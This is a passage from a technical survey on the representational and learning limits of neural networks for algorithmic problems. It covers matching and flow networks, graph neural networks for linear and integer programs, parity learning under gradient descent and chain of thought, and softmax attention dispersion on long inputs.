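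A search that uses the network's bounds finds an exact optimum, even though every number the network produces is approximate. Poor bounds leave more subproblems to examine, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially. OptGNN's possible loss of 12 per cent therefore comes from the limits of polynomial-time algorithms, not from smoothness. Its hyperplane always returns a genuine cut, and more layers can bring its vectors arbitrarily close to the relaxation's optimum. The hardness theorems apply to any network that runs in polynomial time, whether its units are smooth, piecewise linear or Boolean. Assuming P ≠ NP is enough to apply them to networks whose weights a fast procedure can find, as training must. Ruling out better weights that no fast procedure could find requires a stronger assumption, also widely believed, that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

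## Matching and integer feasibility: what linear programs let a network represent

Matching is an easier problem than Max-Cut. A matching is a set of edges in a graph that share no nodes, and the maximum-weight matching problem is to find the one whose edge weights have the largest sum. Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1965. So if a type of network must be enormous to solve this problem exactly, the cause is a limitation of the network rather than the difficulty of the problem.

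### Maxima without error

A ReLU network can compute a maximum exactly, because max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). For example, let the three edges of the path A–B–C–D have non-negative weights a, b and c. The maximum-weight matching consists of either the two outer edges or the middle one, so its weight is max(a + c, b) = a + c + ReLU(b − a − c). This formula uses one ReLU and holds for all non-negative weights.

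The same idea works for any polytope, a bounded region with flat sides such as the feasible region of a bounded linear program. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so the maximum value is the largest of finitely many linear functions, one per corner. That value is therefore a convex piecewise-linear function of the objective's coefficients, and a network can compute it by taking maxima in pairs. Each corner of the matching polytope represents one matching, with a 1 for each chosen edge and a 0 for each other edge. A complete graph on 20 nodes has 654,729,075 matchings that cover every node, so a useful network has to avoid listing them.

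The network outputs the weight of the best matching, not the matching itself. If a = c = 3 and b = 6, the two options on the path tie, and a tiny change in b determines whether the outer edges or the middle one is the best choice. The list of chosen edges therefore changes discontinuously at the tie, so a continuous network cannot output it exactly. Hertrich and Sering (2021), in *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, make the same point about spanning trees. The weight changes gradually, so small errors in the input have only a small effect on it. When the best matching is unique, it can also be recovered from the weight function, whose slope with respect to an edge's weight is 1 if the edge is in the matching and 0 if it is not.

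### Counting inequalities

Linear programming describes a polytope by inequalities instead of corners, and extra variables can make the description much shorter. The points with |x₁| + … + |x₂₀| ≤ 1 form a polytope with 2²⁰ sides, one for each choice of signs, so a direct description needs 1,048,576 inequalities. We can instead add a variable yᵢ for each xᵢ, with −yᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ yᵢ and y₁ + … + y₂₀ ≤ 1. These 41 inequalities allow exactly the same values of the xᵢ. The extension complexity of a polytope P, written xc(P), is the smallest number of inequalities in any such description, however many extra variables it uses.

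Hertrich and Loho (2024) prove in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* that extension complexity limits how small two kinds of network can be. A monotone network has no negative weights. An input-convex network has negative weights only on connections from the inputs, and engineers use it when they know the function they want is convex, as the matching weight is. Each unit in these networks outputs the larger of two weighted sums. A ReLU is the special case where one sum is zero.

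The proof turns the network into a linear program. For each unit that computes y = max(u, v), it replaces the equation with the two inequalities y ≥ u and y ≥ v, so y can exceed the maximum but can't fall below it. Later units put only non-negative weights on y, so any excess raises the final output or leaves it unchanged. The smallest output that the inequalities allow is therefore the network's true output. A network with s units gives a linear program with 2s inequalities, which duality converts into a description of P with the same number of inequalities, so xc(P) ≤ 2s.

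The argument fails when weights between units are negative. For example, the network b − ReLU(b − a) computes the smaller of a and b. If we replace ReLU(b − a) with a variable y that only has to be at least 0 and at least b − a, then b − y can be arbitrarily low.

Thomas Rothvoß proved that the matching polytope of a complete graph on n nodes has extension complexity 2^Ω(n), which means at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0 once n is large. Every monotone or input-convex network that computes the maximum matching weight exactly must therefore have exponential size, whatever its depth or training method. If the network may overestimate by a factor of up to 1 + ε, its size must still grow exponentially in the smaller of n and 1/ε. For a fixed tolerance of 10 per cent, 1/ε is only 10 and the bound is weak, but it rules out networks that stay polynomial in size as the graph grows and the error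 shrinks together.

### Networks that subtract

Ordinary ReLU networks may use negative weights anywhere, which lets networks of polynomial size solve some related problems exactly. For a fixed graph with n nodes, Hertrich and Sering construct a network of size O(n³) (at most a constant times n³) that takes the edge weights and outputs the weight of a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes. For a directed graph with m arcs, they construct a network of size O(m²n²) that takes the arcs' capacities and outputs a maximum flow between two chosen nodes. This network can output the flow along every arc, not just the total, because a maximum flow can vary continuously with the capacities.

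The textbook algorithms don't yield these networks, because they branch on comparisons. The Edmonds–Karp flow algorithm repeatedly sends flow along a shortest path with spare capacity. Raising one arc's capacity from zero to a tiny amount can open a shorter path and completely change the flow after the first round. No continuous function can reproduce that jump. Hertrich and Sering devised a new flow algorithm that uses only weighted sums, maxima and loops of fixed length. It is far slower than the usual algorithms, since m²n² is 10 billion for a graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 arcs. They derive the weights by hand, so their theorem does not show that training would find them.

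The difficulty comes from requiring the network to work for all real-valued weights. If the weights are given as strings of bits, ReLUs can act as logic gates, since ReLU(x + y − 1) is AND and 1 − x is NOT. A polynomial-size network can then run Edmonds's algorithm gate by gate. Hertrich and Loho object that such networks are usually very sensitive to single input bits and don't extend naturally to real-valued inputs.

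### The difference of two linear programs

Hertrich and Loho generalise extension complexity to obtain size limits for networks that subtract. Adding every point of a polytope P to every point of a polytope Q gives a polytope R = P + Q. For any linear objective, the best value over R is the sum of the best values over P and Q. One can therefore find the best value over P by solving one linear program over R and another over Q, then subtracting the second result from the first. The virtual extension complexity vxc(P) is the smallest value of xc(Q) + xc(R) over all such Q and R. It never exceeds xc(P), because Q can be a single point.

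Every ReLU network can be converted into such a pair of linear programs. The identity max(u − w, v) = max(u, v + w) − w moves a subtraction from inside a maximum to outside it. Applying it unit by unit turns the network into the difference of two monotone networks, each of which becomes a linear program as before. Therefore, up to a constant factor, vxc(P) is a lower bound on the size of any ReLU network that optimises over P.

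Hertrich and Loho knew of no polytope for which they could prove that vxc(P) is smaller than xc(P). In *Two Linear Programs Are Better Than One*, Black, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) found a family with an exponential difference. For even n ≥ 4, their polytope Pₙ has one corner for each set of edges on n nodes that forms a graph with at least one connected component with an odd number of nodes. They proved that xc(Pₙ) is at least 2^Ω(n) while vxc(Pₙ) is O(n⁸).

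They obtain the upper bound by constructing a network. Edges with negative weight never help, so the network first sets negative weights to zero. The best edge set then contains everything except the lightest odd cut, which is the lightest set of edges separating an odd number of nodes from the rest. To find the weight of that cut, the network takes these steps:

1. For every pair of nodes, it computes the weight of the lightest cut between them. This equals the maximum flow between them, so Hertrich and Sering's flow network can do it with size O(n⁶).
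2. For each node, it sorts the n − 1 cut weights that involve that node, from smallest to largest, and combines them with alternating signs as λ₁ − λ₂ + λ₃ − … + λₙ₋₁.
3. It takes the smallest of these n alternating sums.

On the path A–B–C–D with edge weights 3, 1 and 3, the lightest cut removes the middle edge, but it leaves two nodes on each side, so it is not odd. The lightest cuts separating A from each of the other three nodes weigh 1, 1 and 3, and their alternating sum is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Starting from any other node also gives 3. This is the weight of the lightest odd cut, which isolates A or D. There are fewer than n² pairs of nodes, so the whole network has size O(n⁸).

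Since xc(Pₙ) is exponential, every input-convex network for the same function needs exponential size. An input-convex network may therefore have to be exponentially larger than an ordinary one, even when the target function is convex.

Black and colleagues also prove a lower bound for ordinary ReLU networks. A matroid is a rule for which subsets of n items count as independent, modelled on sets of edges without cycles in a graph, and a basis is a largest independent set. A greedy algorithm finds the heaviest basis by considering items from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one that preserves independence. For almost every matroid, a ReLU network that computes the heaviest basis's weight exactly must have size 2^Ω(n). The proof uses a counting argument, since there are doubly exponentially many matroids and small networks can express too few functions to cover them. The theorem doesn't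 identify a weakness specific to ReLU networks, because most matroids have no short description and the same kind of count applies to Boolean circuits.

Black and colleagues leave matching open. Nobody has found a polynomial-size ReLU network for maximum-weight matching with real-valued weights or proved that none exists. The question is open even for bipartite graphs, where the nodes form two groups and edges run only between them.

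### Linear programs as graphs

Each of these networks works for one fixed graph or polytope. A graph neural network can instead take the whole problem as its input. The usual encoding has one node for each variable and one for each constraint. An edge connects a variable to each constraint it appears in, and the edge's weight is the variable's coefficient in that constraint.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, prove that this design can distinguish linear programs well enough to solve them. If every such network gives the same output on two linear programs, then either both have solutions or neither does, and their optimal values are equal. If they have optimal solutions, their optimal solutions closest to zero are also the same, up to the order of the variables.

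The reason is that solutions of a linear program can be averaged. Message passing may leave several variables in identical states, no matter how many rounds it runs. If we take any solution and replace each of these variables with the group's average, the constraints still hold and the objective doesn't change. Giving the whole group one value therefore doesn't make the solution any worse.

Chen and colleagues also show that for any finite collection of programs, some network correctly classifies each one as feasible or infeasible and approximates the optimal values and solutions as closely as desired. Over a continuous range of programs, the guarantee holds except on a set whose volume can be made arbitrarily small. Some exception is unavoidable for feasibility because it changes abruptly as the coefficients vary, while the network's score changes continuously. The theorems put no limit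 on the network's size.

### Two problems that message passing cannot tell apart

An integer program requires some or all of the variables to be whole numbers, so averaging the values in a solution can make it invalid. *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Liu et al., 2022) gives an example with six nodes, where each node has a variable that must be 0 or 1 and every edge requires xᵢ + xⱼ = 1. If the edges form a ring of six, the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 satisfy every equation. If they form two separate triangles, there is no solution, because adding the three equations of one triangle gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, and an even number cannot equal 3. If fractions are allowed, setting every variable to ½ solves both problems.

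All six variable nodes start in the same state, and all six constraint nodes start in another. Every variable appears in two constraints, and every constraint contains two variables. In each round, all the variable nodes therefore receive the same messages, as do all the constraint nodes, and these messages are the same in both problems. The network must therefore give both problems the same answer, whatever its weights and number of layers. On the ring, it must also give all six variables the same value, so it cannot output 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

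A short program solves these problems by setting an arbitrarily chosen node to 0 and following the edges, so computational hardness is not the reason. A network that treats identical nodes identically cannot make that arbitrary choice. OptGNN avoids the same obstacle on Max-Cut by starting its vectors at random.

Repeated states are common in practice. For about a quarter of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of integer programs, Chen and colleagues found fewer than half as many distinct states as nodes. They also trained networks on 1,000 small problems built like the ring and the triangles, and none of them, whatever their size, could separate the feasible problems from the infeasible ones. On 1,000 problems without repeated states, large enough networks fitted the training data perfectly.

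### Breaking the symmetry

The simplest remedy gives every node a random number as an extra input. The network can then tell a triangle from a ring of six, because a node's number can travel along the edges and return after three steps in the triangle but only after an even number of steps in the ring. Chen and colleagues prove that for any finite collection of integer programs and any ε > 0, some network with random inputs correctly classifies the feasibility of each program with probability above 1 − ε. However, the answer depends on the random draw. Anyone can check a proposed 0/1 solution by substituting it into the constraints, but a prediction of "infeasible" alone provides no evidence to check.

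Using the same random numbers as input for every problem makes training efficient, but the network then works only for problems of one size. Drawing new numbers for each problem removes that restriction but makes training harder.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs*, reduce the randomness. They first run a conventional program to find groups of interchangeable variables, then number the variables only within each group. They tested this on a steel-production problem with about 23,000 variables, measuring the error against the nearest equivalent of a known good solution. For the half of the variables whose predictions were closest to whole numbers, the total error was 57.7 with no extra inputs, 34.7 with random numbers and 1.5 with the group numbering. For the 90 per cent closest to whole numbers, the group numbering still left an error of 51.1. The predictions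 therefore give a solver a better starting point but are not exact solutions.

Another remedy keeps a state for every pair of nodes instead of every node. *Rethinking the Capacity of Graph Neural Networks for Branching Strategy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies it for strong branching, a rule for choosing which variable to split on in branch and bound. For each candidate variable, the rule solves the linear programs of the two subproblems the split would create and multiplies the two improvements in the bound to get a score. On one benchmark problem, switching off strong branching and the rules that depend on it raised the number of subproblems from 851 to 35,548 and the running time from 61 to 531 seconds. Strong branching took 43 of the 61 seconds, so a network that predicted the scores quickly could save much of that time.

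Vertex cover shows how ordinary message passing can fail to represent strong-branching scores. Consider two graphs, one a ring of eight nodes and the other two triangles plus a pair of nodes joined by two edges. The linear program gives 4 for both, with every variable at ½, but the smallest cover has four nodes in the ring and five in the other graph. On the ring, fixing any variable at 0 or 1 leaves the bound at 4, so every score is 0. In a triangle, fixing a variable at either value raises the bound by ½, so its score is ¼. Message passing gives the same output for both graphs even though their scores differ. For any distribution of problems with finite scores, a network on pairs can approximate the scores to any accuracy, with probability arbitrarily close to one.

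With 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, there are a million pairs of variables alone, and updating each pair involves a sum over all the constraints, which makes a billion terms per layer. *Branching Strategies Based on Subgraph GNNs* (2025) proves that message passing on subgraphs anchored at individual nodes can also approximate strong branching, without this cubic growth in computation. Chen and colleagues also give a fast test, based on which nodes end up in identical states, that identifies problems where ordinary message passing is enough. Even where it isn't, a wrong score makes the search longer but doesn't change its result.

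## Parity: easy to represent, hard to find by gradient descent

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. In the learning problem, someone secretly chooses a subset of the n positions in a string, and the learner sees random strings, each labeled with the parity of its bits at those positions. For example, if the subset is positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 is labeled 1 because all three chosen bits are ones.

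The two comparison functions in the first section were hard to tell apart because they almost never disagree. In contrast, the parity functions of any two different subsets disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a few random examples are usually enough to tell them apart. Small networks can also represent parity exactly, but gradient descent fails to find the hidden subset once that subset is moderately large.

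### A zigzag of ReLUs

Let s be the number of ones among the k chosen bits. A network with k ReLUs can compute

z(s) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − k + 1)

This function rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and repeats, turning at every whole number, so it equals the parity for every possible count s. At s = 3, for instance, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each ReLU gives weight 1 to the chosen bits and weight 0 to the others, so changing the subset only requires changing the first-layer weights.

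The zigzag also tolerates some error. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so thresholding its output at ½ gives the right answer as long as the error in the sum stays below ½. With 30 chosen bits, each bit could be off by almost 1/60.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient can reveal about the hidden subset. Write the correct label of a string x as h(x), now using 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and the network's output as p(x). With the loss ½(p(x) − h(x))² averaged over all strings, the derivative with respect to one weight is

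E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)]

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first average is the same for every target. Everything the derivative reveals about the subset is in the second average, which is the correlation between g and h.

Two different parity functions agree on half of all strings and disagree on the other half, so their correlation is zero. The 2ⁿ parity functions therefore behave like 2ⁿ perpendicular directions of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most E[g²]. If every subset is equally likely, the average squared correlation is at most E[g²]/2ⁿ. Adding this up over all the weights bounds the variance of the gradient across targets:

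variance ≤ G²/2ⁿ

G² is the average squared length of the vector of all the rates g(x), so G sets the gradient's scale. For n = 30, the square root of 2ⁿ is 32,768, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/32,768, or about 0.003% of G. The bound holds for any architecture at any setting of the weights, so extra layers or units don't help unless they make G enormous.

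In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. Averaging over B examples leaves a sampling error of roughly G/√B. For n = 30, this error shrinks to the size of the signal only when B is about a billion, which is about the number of possible inputs. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ReLU networks wide enough to represent every parity function, accuracy stayed at chance once n reached about 30.

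All of this, including the bound, applies only if the subset is unknown. A designer who knows the subset in advance can set the first-layer weights by hand.

### Solving for the subset directly

A conventional algorithm finds the subset easily. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the strings 110, 011 and 111 have parities 1, 1 and 0:

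- v₁ + v₂ = 1
- v₂ + v₃ = 1
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, and the subset is positions 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination does this systematically, using slightly more than n random examples and about n³ operations, or 27,000 for 30 bits. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify the subset, and a computer can extract it quickly. Gradient descent fails because it averages over the examples, and the averages contain almost none of that information.

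### Networks that emulate other learners

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove both a negative and a positive result about learning parity. The negative result applies to training with gradients averaged over the whole distribution and random noise added at each step. For large enough n, a network of polynomial size trained for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps cannot beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10), even if the variance of the noise is only 2^(−n/10). Noise that small would be harmless in the labels, because rounding would remove it.

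The positive result is for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Abbe and Sandon construct a network whose starting weights make it work like a computer. Some of the weights serve as memory, and the updates write to it. Ordinary training then makes the network carry out another learning algorithm step by step. The network can therefore match the accuracy of any polynomial-time algorithm that learns from examples, and it learns parities almost perfectly. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden subset.

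The batch size can be larger than 1 if the gradients are precise enough. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) models precision by rounding each gradient to multiples of a number ρ. Each example contributes 1/b of the average over a batch of b, so coarse rounding can erase its effect. The paper proves that emulation works whenever bρ < 1/8. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², training is no more powerful than a statistical-query algorithm, which learns only from approximate averages over the distribution and cannot learn parities efficiently.

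For a batch of 1,000, 13 bits of precision are enough for emulation, since 1,000/8,192 is just under 1/8. Standard 32-bit arithmetic is more precise than that, so the least realistic assumption in the positive result is the specially built network. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run a learning algorithm this way. They conjecture that networks with ordinary random starting weights fail on functions like large parities even without added noise. Because of their positive result, any proof that gradient descent cannot learn parity must restrict the starting weights, the precision or the batch size. The hardness result in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, for example, covers full-batch gradient descent but not stochastic methods.

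### Small hidden subsets

With fewer hidden bits there are fewer possible targets, so the gradient can contain more information about the correct one. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50, so by the same argument the target-dependent part of the gradient could be as large as 1/140 of the gradient's scale. Statistical-query algorithms need on the order of nᵏ queries to find k hidden bits among n positions, which is feasible for small k.

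Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary training comes close to this limit. They trained 15 network configurations to compute the parity of 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits. For every combination, with a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. On longer strings, the number of steps grew faster than expected from the pattern on small problems.

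In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this difference long before it affects the loss or the accuracy. The timing of the runs doesn't fit a random search, which would sometimes succeed almost at once. They saw no such early success in a million runs. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. For a simplified architecture, they prove that training spends nearly all of its time with an error of at least 49 per cent.

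Gaussian elimination no longer works if some of the labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues note that, even with very few wrong labels, researchers believe every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k. Gradient descent may therefore not be much worse than the best possible method on noisy sparse parities.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, have difficulty even with the parity of a whole string, where there is no hidden subset and the gradient-variance bound doesn't apply. A transformer has a vector for each position in the string. In each layer, attention heads give every position a softmax-weighted average of information from the others.

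In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that no single transformer with hard attention, where each head looks only at the highest-scoring position, can compute parity for inputs of every length. Fixing a few well-chosen input bits draws all the attention to a small number of positions. Flipping a bit anywhere else then changes the parity but not the output. For ordinary softmax attention, Hahn showed that flipping one bit of a length-n input changes the output by at most O(1/n).

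The second result limits how confident the output can be, but it doesn't make exact answers impossible. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity exactly at every length:

1. A head in the first layer averages the whole string, which gives every position the value k/n, where k is the number of ones.
2. At each position i, three ReLUs compute a value that is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise.
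3. Two heads in the second layer average these values, one with more weight on odd positions and the other with more weight on even positions. The first average minus the second is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

When n is even, the size of the final score is 2 tanh(c)/n², where the constant c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, that is about 1.5 millionths, so the sign is right but the margin is tiny. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread, can make the score as large as desired, but only without the small constant that engineers add to avoid dividing by zero. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that also removes the need for position codes that depend on the string's length.

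Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to learn parity, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as the one they constructed to compute it. That solution is fragile because one of its weights, which should equal 1, multiplies the count of ones. If the weight drifts to 1.002, the transformer treats a string with 500 ones as having 501 and gets the wrong answer.

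*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that this fragility is unavoidable. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, this is n for parity, about √n for majority and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. To be very sensitive on long strings, a transformer needs either large weights or a large magnification by layer normalisation, and small random changes to the weights usually destroy that magnification. For a wide transformer that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, the average squared error after even a tiny random change to its weights approaches 1 on long enough strings, which is the same error as always outputting 0.

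Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits agree with the theorem. Some transformers learned parity at these lengths, but their solutions became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. Solutions for majority and for the first bit were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. During training on 25-bit strings, the fragility rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero.

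The theorem also explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones, since any small deviation from the exact weights matters once the strings are long enough. But it only describes the loss landscape around a solution at very long lengths, and doesn't prove that training fails to reach one. It also applies only to encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string, and doesn't cover the decoders used in most language models.

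### Learning parity one step at a time

Recurrent networks, which read a string one bit at a time and update an internal state, learn parity easily and extend it to longer strings. A transformer can work similarly if it writes out intermediate results as a chain of thought. For the string 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and each depends only on the previous parity and the current bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is. When the transformer used these steps, the fragility they measured was still low at lengths of around 300.

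*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) applies the idea to hidden subsets. It arranges the k chosen bits in a tree, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one value is left. With bits written as 1 and −1, the parity of a pair is the product of its two values. A one-layer transformer computes this product by averaging the two values with equal attention, then applying a fixed function that maps 0 to −1 and both 1 and −1 to 1.

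During training, the loss includes the error in every intermediate value, and the network receives the correct earlier values as input, which is called teacher forcing. For large enough inputs, one gradient step is then enough to learn any parity function, given slightly more than n² examples. Multiplying the correct intermediate value by the right pair of earlier values always gives 1, while the product for a wrong pair averages nearly 0, so the gradient identifies the right pair. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, but fewer than 4,400 possible pairs at each step. The trained network's largest error shrinks as the inputs get longer, so taking the sign of its output gives the exact parity.

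This success depends on much more informative training data, because supplying the correct intermediate values requires already knowing the hidden subset and the order in which to combine its bits. Kim and Suzuki's result therefore shows that gradient descent can learn to follow a known algorithm, but it does not show that gradient descent can discover one.

Kim and Suzuki also prove a result for networks that generate their own intermediate values during training. The loss still compares every value with the correct one, but early mistakes now cause errors in later steps. To prevent this, they block each level of the tree until the level below gives informative outputs, and they round the weights to whole numbers after every update. Training then takes log₂ k steps, one for each level. In experiments with 64-bit strings and 32 hidden bits, a network trained only on the final answer never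 did better than chance. A network that generated its own chain without blocking improved on the intermediate values but still failed on the final answer. Networks trained with either teacher forcing or blocking solved the problem.

Later work reduces how much of the chain the network needs. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) shows that revealing part of a worked solution can turn a three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which needs far fewer examples. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string. It also shows that a transformer trained on an easier task, equivalent to checking whether a string's first and last symbols match, can compute parity without further training by repeatedly taking its own answers as input. *A Sharper Picture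 of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning the parity of a whole string with intermediate steps than without them.

A network can also learn to work without the written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes training that starts with the full chain and replaces it with blank symbols in stages, so the hidden layers must do the computation instead.

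*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested how much trained transformers rely on a written chain of steps. Models trained to write the chain computed parity with 100 per cent accuracy at every tested length from 8 to 256, but accuracy fell to between 49.3 and 50.9 per cent when the chain was erased. Other models wrote no chain but were trained on intermediate targets as well as the final answer, and 15 of these 18 runs solved the task. Models trained on the final answer alone learned nothing. The intermediate targets therefore seem to matter more for learning parity than writing out the steps.

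## Attention: picking one item from a long list

Parity depends on every bit of a string, but many algorithms need only one item at a time, such as the largest number in a list or the value most recently saved to memory. An ordinary program looks the item up and gets the same result however long the list is. A transformer uses attention instead. Each item has a key vector, which describes it, and a value vector, which holds its content. An attention head scores every item by the inner product of its key with a query vector, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

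A softmax gives every item some weight, so an attention head returns the right value mixed with a little of all the others. This mixing makes attention trainable because the output changes gradually with the scores, whereas an exact lookup, which gives one item all the weight, jumps from one item to another. On a long list, though, the small weights on the other items can add up to more than the weight on the right one.

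### How large a lead the right item needs

Suppose the right item's score is g higher than those of n − 1 rivals, which all tie. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the right item's weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

If the right item's score is higher than each of the others by g = 10, e^g is about 22,026. The right item then gets an attention weight of 0.996 among 100 items, 0.5 among about 22,000, and 0.02 among a million.

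To keep the weight at a fixed level w, the lead must be

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

which grows like log n. For a weight of 0.99, the lead has to be 9.2 with 100 items and 18.4 with a million. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3.

If the values are bits and a later layer applies a threshold at ½, the answer is right whenever the right item has more than half the weight, even if every other item holds the opposite bit. The weight doesn't have to be near 1. A head that scores the right item 10 higher than every other item is therefore exact on lists of up to 22,027 items and can fail on longer ones.

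### Why standard attention spreads out

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that standard transformers cannot keep a lead growing like log n indefinitely. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie within a fixed range of width δ and that the softmax divides them by a fixed temperature θ. Every weight then lies between e^(−δ/θ)/n and e^(δ/θ)/n. As the list grows, all the weights, including the right item's, shrink in proportion to 1/n, an effect they call dispersion.

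Their theorem shows that the scores stay within a fixed range if the inputs come from a finite vocabulary and every layer is either a continuous function applied to each item separately or softmax attention. A finite vocabulary fits inside a closed, bounded region. A continuous function maps that region to another closed, bounded region, and a weighted average of points in a convex region stays inside it. The queries, the keys and their inner products therefore stay bounded however long the input is. For any ε, every weight is below ε once n exceeds e^(δ/θ)/ε. The theorem does not cover position codes that grow with input length, temperatures that fall towards zero as the input gets longer, or heads that attend to only a fixed number of items.

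The length at which this matters grows exponentially with δ. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The range varied between heads from 2.3 to 14.8 and averaged 5.7. A head with a range of 5.7 can give one token among 4,000 at most 7 per cent of the weight, while a head with a range of 14.8 could give one token among two million more than half. Many heads may not have to single out one token, so a narrow range is not in itself a fault.

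A small network with one attention head was trained to pick the highest-priority item from a set and output its label. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels. During training, each set had 5 to 16 items. Average accuracy over ten runs was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 items, 89.7 on 128, 53.8 on 1,024 and 12.4 on 16,384, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Dispersion is probably not the only cause of this decline. With n random priorities, the average gap between the highest and second highest is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. As the gap shrinks and the number of other items grows, a small error in the scoring function may put the wrong item first.

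They tried a remedy called adaptive temperature, which uses a fitted formula to lower the temperature according to how spread out the weights are. Applied to the trained network without retraining, it raised accuracy from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent on 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent on 16,384. They describe it as an ad hoc fix to which their theorem still applies. Lowering the temperature to zero would make the head always pick the top-scoring item, which reduces accuracy when the wrong item has the top score. Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on thirty textbook algorithms with adaptive temperature in every head, did better on nearly all of them than the same model without adaptive temperature.

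### Reproducing hard attention

Hard attention puts all the attention weight on the highest-scoring item. If several items tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost, or divides the weight equally. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a softmax can do this with one set of parameters for all input lengths. It does so by lowering the temperature as the input gets longer, or by using position codes that grow.

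One construction finds the most recent relevant item in a list of n. After scaling, an item's score is 3 times its position, plus 6n if it is relevant. The most recent relevant item therefore outscores each earlier relevant item by 3 times the distance between them. An irrelevant item can gain less than 3n from a later position, which is not enough to offset the 6n. Every other item thus scores lower than the correct one by at least 3 times its distance from it, so the total weight on the other items stays small however large n is. If the values are bits, the output is within 4e^(−3), or about 0.2, of the correct bit.

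Two ReLUs then remove the remaining error. The function 2 ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ¾) is exactly 0 when x ≤ ¼ and exactly 1 when x ≥ ¾, so the next layer receives true bits. Yang and colleagues use this method to reproduce every transformer that uses leftmost or rightmost hard attention and has no position information beyond the order of its inputs.

Hard attention that divides the weight among ties is more difficult to reproduce exactly, because the averages can take many values and two ReLUs cannot round them all correctly. Rounding to p bits with ℓ layers of m ReLUs requires (2m)^ℓ to be at least 2^p, so two layers need at least 128 units each to round to 16 bits. Yang and colleagues prove only that soft attention can approximate this kind of hard attention to within a chosen error. The temperature it needs depends on the input length and the gap between the highest score and the next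 highest.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Two earlier groups found that scaling scores by log n in trained transformers can improve performance on longer inputs. *Learning to Focus* (2025) instead learns a temperature for each layer from the layer's input, and keeps it between a fixed minimum and maximum because performance suffered when it drifted too far. With a positive minimum, the dispersion lemma still applies, though the weights stay sharp for longer as the input grows.

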